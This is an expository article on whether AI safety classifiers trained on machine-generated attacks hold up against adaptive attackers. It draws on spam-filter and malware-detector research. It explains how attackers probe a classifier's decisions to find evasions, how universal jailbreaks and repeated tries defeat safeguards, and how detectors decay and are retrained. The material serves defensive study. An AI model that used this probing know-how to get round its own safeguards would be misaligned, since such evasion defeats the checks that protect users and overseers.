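# Do safety classifiers trained on machine-generated attacks hold up against people who adapt?

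## What the question means and how it can be measured

A safety classifier is a model that decides whether to block an input to an AI system, an output from it, or a whole exchange. Companies add these classifiers to their chatbots because a chatbot's own training to refuse harmful requests is unreliable. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting an AI system that get past its safeguards. Some safety classifiers are small statistical models, and others, known as guard models, are separate language models. Developers train many safety classifiers mostly on synthetic data, which is written by a language model rather than collected from people. The question is whether these classifiers still work once people study them and change tactics.

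An input classifier reads the user's prompt before the main model answers. An output classifier reads the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it, so that the system can stop it partway. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives a new score at every token (a word or piece of a word). An exchange classifier judges the answer together with the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) switched to this design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* because some answers look harmless until one knows what the user asked. Guardrails also differ in how much text they judge at once, and *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes single tokens, whole prompts or responses, and entire conversations.

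### Why machines write the training data

A classifier learns from labelled examples of harmful and harmless content. Harmless examples are plentiful, but harmful ones are hard to get, for largely unrelated reasons. Labelling them requires trained reviewers to spend their days reading objectionable material, and the law restricts some of it. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report that the chipmaker NVIDIA used synthetic examples where real material was scarce, legally restricted or unsafe for annotators to write. The most obvious source of real examples is live user traffic. It would also provide the best test of a jailbreak detector, but data privacy restrictions rule it out, as Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime*. Safety training makes the shortage worse because a better-behaved model produces fewer bad outputs to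 learn from, as Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*.

Developers can avoid all of these problems with little effort by having a language model write the training examples. In the method of Sharma and colleagues, the developers write a list of plain-language rules, a "constitution", that sets out permitted and restricted content. A model without the usual training against harmful answers then writes requests and replies to fit the rules. Further steps translate and paraphrase these examples and combine them with known jailbreak techniques. When the rules change, the developers can generate a new training set without waiting for real attacks.

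The weakness is that the generator works from techniques the developers could already describe. More generally, *Fence* (2026), a paper on small guard models, acknowledges that it is difficult to ensure that synthetic data match real use in meaning and distribution, and then proposes a fix. Deshpande and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they steered a model's internal activity towards bad behaviour. As they steered more strongly, the model's outputs became less varied.

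### Three different tests

The easiest way to test such a classifier is to set aside some of the synthetic examples, train on the rest and score the classifier on those set aside. Because all the examples come from the same generator, a high score may mean only that the classifier has learned the generator's typical phrasing. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained several detectors on one machine-generated benchmark and tested them on a second, where none ranked the cases better than chance. Within each benchmark, surface features such as the generator's templates or fixed attack strings were enough to separate the classes.

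A harder test leaves whole types of attack out of the training data and scores the classifier on those. A classifier that does well has learned something from one type of attack that carries over to another. The test is still static, meaning that it uses a fixed set of attacks chosen without regard to the defence. Novelty alone lowers accuracy. Every guard model in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did worse on newly written prompts than on public ones.

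Answering the title question requires testing the classifier against an adaptive adversary, an attacker who observes how a defence responds and changes tactics to beat it. Such testing is called red teaming when the system's owner permits it and the aim is to find weaknesses. Scores from adaptive and non-adaptive tests can differ enormously. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Their human attackers succeeded in every scenario they tried. Few evaluations include adaptive attackers; Abbasi and colleagues found them in only one of the eleven they audited.

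### The attacker's choice, stated formally

The formal version is older than chatbots. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, described spam filtering as a game between a classifier and a sender who pays for every change to a message. Write f(x) = 1 if the classifier blocks message x and f(x) = 0 if it lets x pass. Let c(x, x′) be the cost of turning x into x′, and let v be what getting through is worth to the attacker. If f(x) = 0, the attacker sends x as it is. If f(x) = 1, the attacker sends

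A(x) = the cheapest x′ for which f(x′) = 0, c(x, x′) < v, and x′ still serves the purpose of x.

If no such x′ exists, changing the message is not worth the trouble. The condition about purpose rules out many changes. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a spam message that links to malware. Deleting the link might get the message past the filter, but it would also make the message useless to its sender. Jailbreaks have the same limit, since an attacker gains little from a request disguised so heavily that the model can no longer answer it well.

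The classifier f appears inside the formula, which matters because changing the classifier also changes the messages that arrive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys the general theory of models whose deployment alters the data they meet. In its notation, D(θ) is the data that arrive after the release of a model with parameters θ. A static test measures the model's error on a fixed collection D₀, but the error that matters is the one on D(θ), and the two need not be close. A classifier can get every item in D₀ right and still fail on each of them after one easy rewording.

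Retraining on D(θ) produces a new model, which in turn changes the data. Under strong smoothness and convexity conditions, repeated retraining converges on a model that is the best available for the data that results from its own use. Neural networks do not meet the convexity condition, and even a model that is stable in this sense may not have the lowest error overall. So whether retraining catches up with attackers has to be measured.

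The formula also overestimates the attacker, because Dalvi and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the classifier completely. A real attacker has to find out by trial and error what gets through, and the effort this takes may be most of the protection a classifier provides. Keeping the classifier secret gives only limited protection, because outsiders can often learn a good deal about it from its decisions, as Hardt and colleagues observe.

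### Drift, and change aimed at the defence

Let x be a message and y its correct label. The joint distribution p(x, y) is the product of p(x), the distribution of incoming messages, and p(y|x), the distribution of correct labels for a given message. A new style of jailbreak changes p(x). If a company prohibits something it used to allow, the correct label for the same message changes, which changes p(y|x).

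Writers use the term "concept drift" differently. Some reserve it for changes in p(y|x) and call a change in p(x) alone "virtual drift". *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies it to any change in the joint distribution, and Piet and colleagues use it while assuming that p(y|x) stays fixed. The broad sense suits safety classifiers better. In that sense, concept drift is change over time in the data a classifier encounters that makes what it learned fit less well. The word "virtual" is also misleading for new jailbreaks. The true boundary between harmful and harmless has not changed, but the classifier learned it only for the kinds of input in its training examples, and the new attacks are unlike those examples.

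A more important distinction is between drift that would have happened anyway and change aimed at the defence. Users take up new topics and jailbreaks go in and out of fashion on forums whatever classifier is running, but an adaptive adversary changes tactics because of the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues complained in 2004 that the standard methods for drift allowed for data that changed over time, but not for change that was "a function of the classifier itself". Last week's traffic is a fair guide to next week's under ordinary drift, but releasing a retrained classifier gives an adaptive adversary a reason to change tactics again.

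A classifier's retraining regime is the rule for when developers retrain it, on which data, and with labels from whom. In self-training, an earlier version of the classifier labels the new data. This costs almost nothing, but an attack that the old version missed enters the next training set marked "harmless". In active learning, people label a small number of new items, chosen because they should improve the classifier the most.

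### Counting the errors

A classifier's false negative rate is the share of attacks it lets through, which *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, calls the "miss rate". The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Neither rate means much alone, since a classifier that blocks everything has a false negative rate of zero. Developers can usually lower one rate, while raising the other, by changing the score above which the classifier blocks an item.

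Recall is the share of attacks the classifier catches, so it equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of blocked items that were attacks. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It ranges from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in some papers.

Precision and F1 depend on how common attacks are, so laboratory scores can mislead. In traffic with one million harmless exchanges and 100 attacks, a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1% would block 1,000 harmless exchanges. Even if it caught all 100 attacks, only 100 of its 1,100 alarms would be real, a precision of 9%. The table shows how a classifier that catches 90% of attacks scores on an evenly split test set and on this traffic.

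| | Test set: 1,000 attacks, 1,000 harmless | Traffic: 100 attacks, 1,000,000 harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless items blocked | 1 | 1,000 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Precision | 99.9% | 8.3% |
| F1 score | 0.95 | 0.15 |

The classifier is the same in each column. Published tests tend to resemble the left column. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets.

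The harm from low precision depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system only refuses to answer, it annoys 1,000 users in a million, which a company might accept. If each alarm goes to a human reviewer or counts towards a ban, ten innocent cases for every guilty one is a serious problem. Low precision also harms retraining, because a developer who feeds those alarms back as examples of attacks is mostly teaching the classifier to block harmless requests.

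### One attacker, many tries

A false negative rate describes single attempts, and attackers seldom stop at one. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1%, that comes to 63% after 100 tries and about 95% after 300. On this arithmetic, almost anyone who can spend a weekend trying will get past a classifier that stops 99% of attacks. Reducing p to 0.1% raises the number of tries needed for 95% to about 3,000. Adding layers of defence helps more. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) extends the formula to several defences in a row. If two independent classifiers each miss 1% of attacks, the chance that at least one of 300 tries gets past both is only about 3%. But two classifiers trained on the same synthetic data may well share blind spots, in which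 case the second adds much less.

Real tries are not independent either, which can make persistence more or less effective than it would be if they were. Repeats of one technique tend to all fail or all succeed, as Lohn points out about computer worms, so 300 variants of one idea may amount to only a handful of separate attempts. Requests also differ in difficulty. An average success rate of 1% could mean that one harmful request in a hundred always gets through and the others never do, in which case trying again doesn't help. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows mathematically that, in less extreme cases, the chance of continued failure on any one problem shrinks exponentially with more tries, while success averaged over many problems can improve far more slowly.

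Attackers can learn from each refusal, so p rises as they keep trying. The extreme case is a universal jailbreak, a single jailbreak that works across most harmful requests in a domain. Finding one may take hundreds of attempts, but afterwards p is close to 1 for anyone who has it. However, each try also risks detection. If that risk is 1% per try, only about 5% of attackers complete 300 tries unnoticed. The simple formula therefore shows why persistence is a danger, but it predicts actual outcomes poorly. A better guide is the number of hours skilled people spend in real tests before finding the first universal jailbreak.

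### What would count as a yes or a no

The answer would be a clear yes if the classifier held up against skilled people who know roughly how it works, can see what it blocks, have good reason to beat it and spend a long time trying. The false negative rate on their attacks would stay close to the rate on held-out synthetic attacks, nobody would find a universal jailbreak worth the effort and money it took, and the false positive rate would stay low enough for ordinary users to tolerate. The answer would be a qualified yes if the classifier failed at first but retraining closed each gap faster than attackers found the next one, using no more human labelling than a company could sustain.

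The classifiers do not hold up if people regularly get past them while scores on synthetic tests remain high, and each retraining works only until attackers adjust. They also do not hold up if they stop attackers only at a setting that blocks much harmless use.

Showing that a classifier fails takes less evidence than showing that it holds up. One good attack can establish that a given version fails, but testing can never prove a defence robust, only fail to break it, as Nasr and colleagues stress. A positive result therefore means only that the classifier withstood a certain number of people, working for a certain number of hours with a certain knowledge of the system. A failure, in turn, does not show that synthetic data caused it, because a classifier trained on attacks written by people might have fallen to the same attacker. Testing whether the synthetic data was responsible requires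 a comparison that changes only the source of the training data and keeps the classifier and the attackers the same.

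## Spam filters: how senders adapted and what kept the filters working

Email spam filters have faced adversaries who adapt for much longer than AI safeguards have. According to Joshua Goodman, Gordon Cormack and David Heckerman in *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (2007), Microsoft trained an early filter on mail that 20 users had collected and labelled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. This worked well enough at first because spam changed little and could be recognized by words like "free" and "money". Once such filters became common, spammers learned which words to avoid and which harmless ones to add.

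### How added words change the score

The trick works because of how a naive Bayes filter, the simplest kind that learns from examples, scores a message. The filter estimates from labelled mail how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, and gives the word a weight:

weight = log [P(word | spam) ÷ P(word | legitimate)]

Each word's weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message, plus a constant for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence, so "meeting" lowers the total by the same amount in an advertisement for pills as in a note from a colleague.

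The table gives an example with made-up weights, a constant of zero and a threshold of 2. Words not listed have a weight of zero. The last column assumes the filter has been retrained after spammers used the four harmless words so heavily that they became equally common in spam and legitimate mail.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| pills | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| free | +1.5 | +1.5 |
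| order | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| meeting | −1.0 | 0 |
| attached | −0.9 | 0 |
| Tuesday | −0.8 | 0 |
| regards | −0.7 | 0 |
| Spam with "pills", "free", "order" | 5.3, blocked | 5.3, blocked |
| The same spam plus the four harmless words | 1.9, let through | 5.3, blocked |
| "Are you free Tuesday to discuss the order?" | 1.5, let through | 2.3, blocked |

Retraining stops the attack in this example, but it also blocks the colleague's note, which had got through only because it contained "Tuesday". A real filter uses far more words, so the harm to legitimate mail may not be this obvious.

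### Finding the right words

The number of words a spammer must add to get a message past a filter depends mostly on whether the spammer can test the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), attacked a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter. Both add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter adjusts all its weights together to separate the training examples as well as possible. They trained both filters on 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users and set each to a false positive rate of 10%. Then they counted the added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through.

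Spammers had trouble guessing which words would get a message past a filter. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already been padding their mail with them. Common English words helped, but it usually took more than a thousand to get a message through. The best guesses were words that were frequent in ordinary writing, such as news articles, and rare in spam. Spammers who could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked did much better than those who guessed.

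| Attacker's method | Naive Bayes: words needed (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words needed (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, no feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Any words that tests show to help | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The strongest words, found by more tests | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter had 31% fewer false negatives than the other filter on ordinary mail, but it did much worse against an attacker with feedback. It gave a few words very large negative weights, and the attacker could find those words by testing, so nine words were enough to defeat it. A static test would have favored the filter that was more vulnerable to this attack.

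Lowd and Meek point out that sending tens of thousands of test messages is reasonable if it gets ten million emails delivered. They also considered making the filter give random wrong answers to confuse such tests. But an attacker can repeat each test and average the results, and the deliberate errors make the filter worse for everyone else.

In one study, frequent retraining was the only remedy the researchers found effective. Spammers in their experiment could add up to 100 words per message, drawn from a list of 1,000 that earlier tests had shown to help spam get through. With these words added, the naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. The researchers then retrained each filter with 5,000 extra, more heavily weighted messages, in which the spam contained the added words. Both filters went back to blocking about as much spam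 as before the attack.

The recovery is impressive, but the attacker in this experiment never looked for new words after the filter changed. Lowd and Meek acknowledge that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. The experiment is also an early case of training on synthetic attacks, in the loose sense that a program modified the spam. The same method produced the test attacks, so we can't tell from this experiment whether machine-made examples prepare a filter for changes that people think of themselves.

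A list of unrelated words at the bottom of an email is easy to spot, and Lowd and Meek suggested in 2005 that a spammer could hide the words in plausible sentences, perhaps with a language model. They called this the more sophisticated option, but a chatbot can now write those sentences. A defender can generate training examples just as easily. Testing whether those examples help against spam that people write requires human-written spam from senders who had no part in making the training set.

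### A filter that expects the attack

Retraining reacts to attacks that have already arrived. Dalvi and colleagues tried to build a filter that anticipates the sender's next move. In their game, the sender tries to get past the filter while changing the message as little as possible. If every added word counts as an equal change, the sender's best plan against naive Bayes is to add the words that lower the spam score most and stop once the score is low enough to pass. The researchers let the sender add up to 20 words.

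Their filter works backwards from this plan. As before, A(x) is the message sent in place of x. When a message x′ arrives, the filter estimates how likely spammers are to produce it:

P_A(x′ | spam) = the sum of P(x | spam) over every x for which A(x) = x′

In the example above, the padded spam scores 1.9, and removing any one of the four harmless words would put it back over the threshold of 2. This is the kind of message a sender would produce by adding only as many words as needed to pass the filter. The filter therefore counts the probability of the original pill advertisement towards that of the padded version, and may block a message that plain naive Bayes would let through.

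The researchers tested the new filter on a linguistics mailing list that had received 481 spam messages. Plain naive Bayes missed 94 of the unaltered messages. When the sender added words, it missed all 481, while the new filter, which was built to account for such additions, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the sender replaced words with synonyms instead, plain naive Bayes missed 408 and the new filter missed 164.

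These results depend on each side knowing the other's costs and on the sender knowing everything about the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call the second condition unrealistic. The sender must also be unaware that the filter has changed, because otherwise the filter works backwards from the wrong plan.

Assuming a clever opponent creates another problem. Under the formula, spammers always disguise a message when they can do so easily. The filter therefore classifies a message as legitimate if it looks like spam that could easily have been disguised but wasn't. This is partly why the new filter had so few false positives, but it also means that a spammer who changes nothing could get through. The experiment included no such spammers, but they are common in real mail.

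The researchers also ran the game for many rounds, training each new filter on the latest messages as labelled by the previous filter. When senders could only add words, neither side settled on a fixed strategy. The filter learned to treat the harmless words that spammers added as signs of spam, so spammers dropped them. The next filter then saw little spam containing those words and treated them as harmless again, so spammers went back to using them. A developer who retrains only on the newest attacks could create the same cycle, and the natural precaution is to keep old attacks in the training set.

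### Which tricks died out

Calton Pu and Steve Webb looked for this kind of turnover in real spam in 2006. They used SpamAssassin, a free filter with hundreds of handwritten rules that each detect a particular feature of spam, and tracked how often the rules matched archived messages over time. *Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) reports that of the 495 techniques in Pu and Webb's study, 236 fell to zero or nearly so, 64 persisted, and 195 fluctuated or showed a mixture of patterns. In their own replication on 169,274 messages, Irwin and Friedman classed 51% of techniques as extinct and 31% as persistent. Around half died out in both studies, but the comparison is rough because Pu and Webb hadn't published their exact criteria and the replication also counted consistently absent techniques as extinct.

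Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages collected between 1998 and 2010 (*Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, 2010). The rules introduced in each release except the newest matched less spam after that release came out. One malformed message identifier fell from 23% of spam to 1% after a release began to detect it, while illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%.

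The paper interprets the general decline as a sign that spammers noticed the new rules. That is probably part of the reason, but ordinary drift would produce a similar curve. Developers write rules to fit recent spam, so the rules would fit later spam less well even if no spammer ever looked at them.

Hotmail's records are better evidence that spammers reacted to filters, because the use of two similar tricks changed in opposite directions. According to Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 5% of spam sent to Hotmail in 2003 disguised words by encoding ordinary letters in an unusual way. This was easy to detect, and its share fell to 0% in 2004 after filters began detecting it. Breaking up words with invisible formatting code was harder to detect in all its forms, and its share rose from 7% in 2003 to 15% in 2004. Goodman and colleagues also report that spammers adapted within a week of deployment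 to some filtering techniques that had worked well on a broad range of past mail.

Some rules last much longer. In May 2005, a SpamAssassin rule that detected a particular format in the dividers between parts of an email matched 17% of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (jmason.ie, 2005), a post by one of the filter's developers, used this example to argue that some very successful rules keep working long after they become public. Perhaps the spammers did not know their software left this mark, or did not think it worth fixing.

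Old tricks also survive because spam comes from many different senders. In 2010, SpamAssassin's newest rules were the best match for only about 60% of that year's spam, and older releases did better on the rest. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some senders were still using old bulk-mail software, and recommend combining old and new filters. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (Betts, Biddle and colleagues, 2024) studies how attackers still use hidden formatting to get past modern filters.

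It is less clear that spam got harder to catch. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. Yet when they tested old and new filters on old and new mail, they found that the age of the mail made no material difference. Spammers may have been rotating through tricks without making much progress. If so, a filter's owner has to keep updating it, but the task does not get harder each year.

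### The length of each round

If every filter eventually fails, the important measure is how long attackers go unblocked each time. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook organised its defences around this idea. It divides each round between attacker and defender into four phases. In "Attack", nobody has detected the campaign. In "Detect", the system has noticed it but is still preparing a response, which may include training a new model. In "Defense", the response blocks the attack. In "Mutate", the attacker has realised the attack is blocked and is working on a new version. Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two.

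One phishing campaign grew for hours by taking over accounts and using them to send more messages. Facebook's system detected it in the eighth hour, began blocking it immediately, and reduced it further by returning the stolen accounts to their owners. Because attacks can grow like this, Stein and colleagues prefer a classifier with a 2% false positive rate now, while an attack affects 1,000 users, to one with a 1% rate a day later, when it affects 100,000.

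Facebook hid its response to lengthen the later phases. A suspected phisher could still see the phishing messages in the account, but the intended victims could not, so the phisher took longer to realise that anything had changed. Facebook also favoured signals that were hard for attackers to change, such as their network addresses, over the wording of messages. This account comes from Facebook's own engineers, who describe the design in detail but do not say what share of attacks got through.

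### What the mail companies had besides the text

By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received as spam or good mail. The company could train a new filter from scratch on over a million messages in about an hour. The volunteers had good reason to help because they didn't want spam. Their labels also didn't depend on the filter's judgment, so spam that it had missed could enter the next training set with the correct label. Spammers can file false reports, so Facebook limited how many reports each user could make and assigned reputations to reporters.

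Unlike spam filters, AI providers can't rely on user reports to find most of the attacks they miss, because the person who sees a jailbreak's harmful answer is the one who asked for it and is unlikely to report it. People do complain when their harmless requests get blocked, so the labels users provide are mostly about false positives. Users may also report attacks that hijack their AI agent through instructions hidden in a web page or email, if they notice them. Providers have to find other missed attacks themselves, by paying red teamers, reviewing traffic where privacy rules allow it, or watching where people share jailbreaks.

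Sender reputation is more promising. Mail companies blocked addresses with a history of sending spam, and spammers can't change an address as easily as they can reword a message. Ramachandran and Feamster, in *Understanding the Network-Level Behavior of Spammers*, studied more than 10 million spam messages collected over 18 months and found that network behaviour was less changeable than message content. Spammers could still get around blocking with extra effort or money. Some sent tens of millions of messages from one address in the hour before the next blocklist update, and at least one supplier rented out hijacked home computers for $3 a month each.

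A company that runs its own AI model can do better than this, because its users have accounts, often with payment details and a long history. It can detect and ban an account that keeps sending requests close to the classifier's threshold. The thousands of test messages in Lowd and Meek's experiment would stand out. This protection is weaker where new accounts are free, and it disappears if attackers can download the classifier, because they can then test it on their own computers as often as they like without being detected.

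Mail companies had trouble imposing other burdens on senders. Proposals to charge a tiny fee per email, or to make the sender's computer solve a puzzle, would work only if widely adopted, so few people would adopt them early. But Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman report that such measures were "surprisingly successful" against people sending spam *from* Hotmail, where a single company controlled the service. An AI provider also controls its own service, so it can charge for use, limit the number of requests and check identities without anyone else's agreement.

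But these obstacles hinder a spammer more than somebody who wants a single dangerous answer. Spam is profitable only in bulk, and each extra message is another chance for a recipient to report it or for a filter to match it to known spam. A jailbreaker may need to succeed only once. The provider also has a harder time hiding that it has blocked an attempt, because the attacker sees the refusal immediately. If the provider discovers a successful jailbreak eight hours later, it can close the account and retrain the classifier, but the attacker already has the answer.

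## Malware detectors: measured decay and the cost of retraining

Research on malware gives the best measurements of how fast a classifier decays as its opponents change. Several large collections of malicious programs record when each program appeared, so a researcher can train a detector on one year's programs, test it on later ones and track its score month by month. The labels usually come from VirusTotal, a public service that runs a file through many antivirus scanners.

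Malware authors use the same service. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) reports that they often submit early versions of a program to public scanners and change the code until no scanner detects it. That makes them adaptive adversaries, like the spammers who sent test messages in Lowd and Meek's experiment.

Most of these studies test research models, however, while the malware writers were trying to evade commercial scanners. Harmless apps also change as developers update them. The decay figures therefore combine ordinary drift with evasion aimed at other detectors. A detector that malware writers could test directly would probably decay faster.

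### Three rules for testing over time

By the late 2010s, papers on Android malware were reporting F1 scores of up to 0.99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that faulty tests had inflated these scores, and proposed three rules:

1. Every training example must be older than every test example.
2. In each test period, the harmless and malicious programs must come from the same dates.
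3. The test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

Researchers commonly broke the first rule by shuffling programs from all years before dividing them into training and test sets. Malware comes in families of close variants, so the shuffled training set usually contains variants of the malware in the test set. In real use, a detector also has to classify families that appeared after its training.

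Breaking the second rule lets a detector succeed by telling old apps from new ones. If all the malware in a dataset predates some Android function, any app in it that uses the function must be harmless, and the detector can learn this without learning anything about malware. The third rule matters because precision rises with the share of malware in the test, as it does with the share of attacks in tests of safety classifiers. Estimates of the share of Android apps that are malware ran from 6% to 19%, and Pendlebury and colleagues chose 10%. One of the papers they re-examined had used 86%.

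They then retested published detectors on 129,728 apps, training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. Drebin, a linear model that uses features such as an app's permissions, scored 0.91 on shuffled data and 0.58 under the three rules. A neural network using Drebin's features scored 0.64. MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, had the best published score of the three, but it fell from 0.97 in conditions like those of its original paper to 0.32, the lowest score. Most of the errors were missed malware. Drebin missed 3,851 malicious apps and wrongly flagged 965 harmless ones.

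### Area Under Time

The realistic scores for whole detectors need a way of combining many months into one number. Pendlebury and colleagues call theirs Area Under Time, or AUT. Let f₁, f₂, …, f_N be the detector's scores in N successive periods. Then

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂)/2 + (f₂ + f₃)/2 + … + (f_{N−1} + f_N)/2] ÷ (N − 1)

AUT is the area under the curve, calculated with the trapezoid rule and divided by the number of intervals between periods, so a detector that is perfect in every period scores 1. Suppose a detector has F1 scores of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.30 in four consecutive months. The averages of neighbouring months are 0.85, 0.75 and 0.50. Their sum, 2.10, divided by the three intervals gives an AUT of 0.70.

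A detector that scored 0.70 every month would have the same AUT as the first one, which had almost stopped working by the fourth month. Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, therefore also calculate AUT over shorter windows. They trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it over the next four years, using 259,230 apps in all. Its AUT was 0.50 for the whole period, but 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second and 0.39 in each of the last two.

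The decline was uneven. Drebin's score fell to 0.31 early in the third year, climbed back to 0.55 late in the fourth, and dropped to 0.14 in the final three months. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, saw similar recoveries in detectors that nobody had retrained, and suggest that malware authors had reused older variants. The neural network did better than Drebin in the second year, but this apparent advantage disappeared over the full four years, for which its AUT was 0.49.

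### Slower decay on Windows and in PDF files

Kan and colleagues found much less drift outside Android. A Windows detector trained on the first three months of 2017 had an AUT of 0.80 over the next 21 months, and a PDF detector had an AUT of 0.97. They suggest that Windows malware changes more slowly because Windows does, and that the PDF format is stable. If so, much of the decay on Android comes from changes in the platform and would have happened without any adversary.

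Neither comparison is very reliable. The PDF test lasted only ten weeks. In the Windows data, a program counted as malicious only if at least 40 scanners flagged it, while four were enough in the Android data. The higher threshold probably excluded much of the Windows malware that was best at evading detection. But Saul and colleagues also found fairly slow decay in a different Windows collection, where a fixed detector's F1 score fell from 0.975 to 0.91 after a year.

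Saul and colleagues slowed the decay by changing the data the detector uses. They had a language model, Gemini 3, write detection rules from VirusTotal's records of how each program behaved in an isolated test environment. The model wrote 13,998 rules, and they discarded any that flagged a harmless program in the first month's data or failed other checks. They combined the remaining 8,648 with a conventional detector and the language model's assessment of each record. The combined system still had an F1 score of 0.975 after a year without retraining.

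This is probably because malware authors can easily disguise a program's code but can't change its behaviour much without losing the function they wrote it for. Facebook favoured network addresses over message wording for a similar reason. But the test malware dates from 2019 and 2020, years before Google trained Gemini 3. The model may have learned about that malware from reports published since then, which would break the first of the three rules.

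### What each retraining regime costs

Most detectors need retraining, and labeling the programs takes the most work. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs a day by hand. They compared several ways of maintaining a detector, taking this work into account, and Kan and colleagues repeated the comparison over four years. In active learning, the researchers took the programs the detector was least sure about each month and added them to the training set with correct labels. With rejection, the detector quarantined programs it was unsure about for people to check, instead of classifying them. The table shows the results for Drebin.

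| Regime | Items for people to check, 2 years | AUT, 2 years | Items for people to check, 4 years | AUT, 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rejection of uncertain items | 10,283 | 0.72 | 29,391 | 0.54 |
| Active learning, 1% of items | 709 | 0.71 | 1,993 | 0.63 |
| Active learning, 5% | 3,589 | 0.78 | 10,052 | 0.70 |
| Active learning, 25% | 17,989 | 0.82 | 50,355 | 0.76 |
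| Monthly retraining on everything | 71,988 | 0.82 | 201,490 | 0.79 |

Labelling 1% of new apps, or about 30 a month in the two-year test, brought roughly half the benefit of labelling all of them. Labelling more than 25% brought no further benefit over two years and only a little over four. Labelling every app would have taken about 100 labels a day, more than the estimated capacity of an average company, even though the test data were only a small sample of real apps. Microsoft alone reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025.

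Even when retrained monthly on every app, Drebin scored well below the 0.91 it had reached on shuffled data. Some of the loss must therefore occur within the month between retrainings.

Over two years, rejection gave people more than ten times as many items to check as 1% active learning did, for about the same score. Over four years, it scored much lower. It reduced MaMaDroid's AUT to 0.28, compared with 0.32 when nothing was done. Rejection helps only when a detector assigns low confidence to the items it gets wrong. Malware that the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence is never quarantined, and the simple form of active learning used here misses it too.

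Pendlebury and colleagues also raised the AUT without any new labels. They removed harmless apps from the training set until malware made up 25% of it instead of 10%, which made Drebin more likely to flag an app. Drebin's AUT rose from 0.58 to 0.62, but its false positives more than doubled, from 965 to 2,156. MaMaDroid's AUT rose more, from 0.32 to 0.53, while its false positives went from 274 to 4,160. These changes are improvements as measured by F1, but they might not be for a company whose customers kept losing harmless apps.

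### Choosing better items to label

Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023), in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, tried to make each label more useful. They started with a detector trained on one year of apps, whose F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. A detector they never retrained missed an average of 38% of malware over the whole test, which ran to the end of 2018.

Their method first trains a network to place apps on a kind of map, with members of one malware family close together, different malware families fairly near each other, and malware far from harmless apps. The detector then predicts a label for each new app, and the method measures how badly that label fits the app's nearest neighbours on the map. An app from a new family tends to land between the malicious and harmless regions, where its neighbours have conflicting labels, so it gets a high uncertainty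 score and the method sends it to an analyst. A slightly altered member of a known family lands near the rest of that family and doesn't need a label from the analyst.

The next table compares false negative rates with those of a linear detector that selected the items it classified with the least confidence. This was usually the strongest earlier method. False positive rates stayed below 1% throughout.

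| Labels per month | 2013–2018, earlier method | 2013–2018, new method | 2020–2021, earlier method | 2020–2021, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
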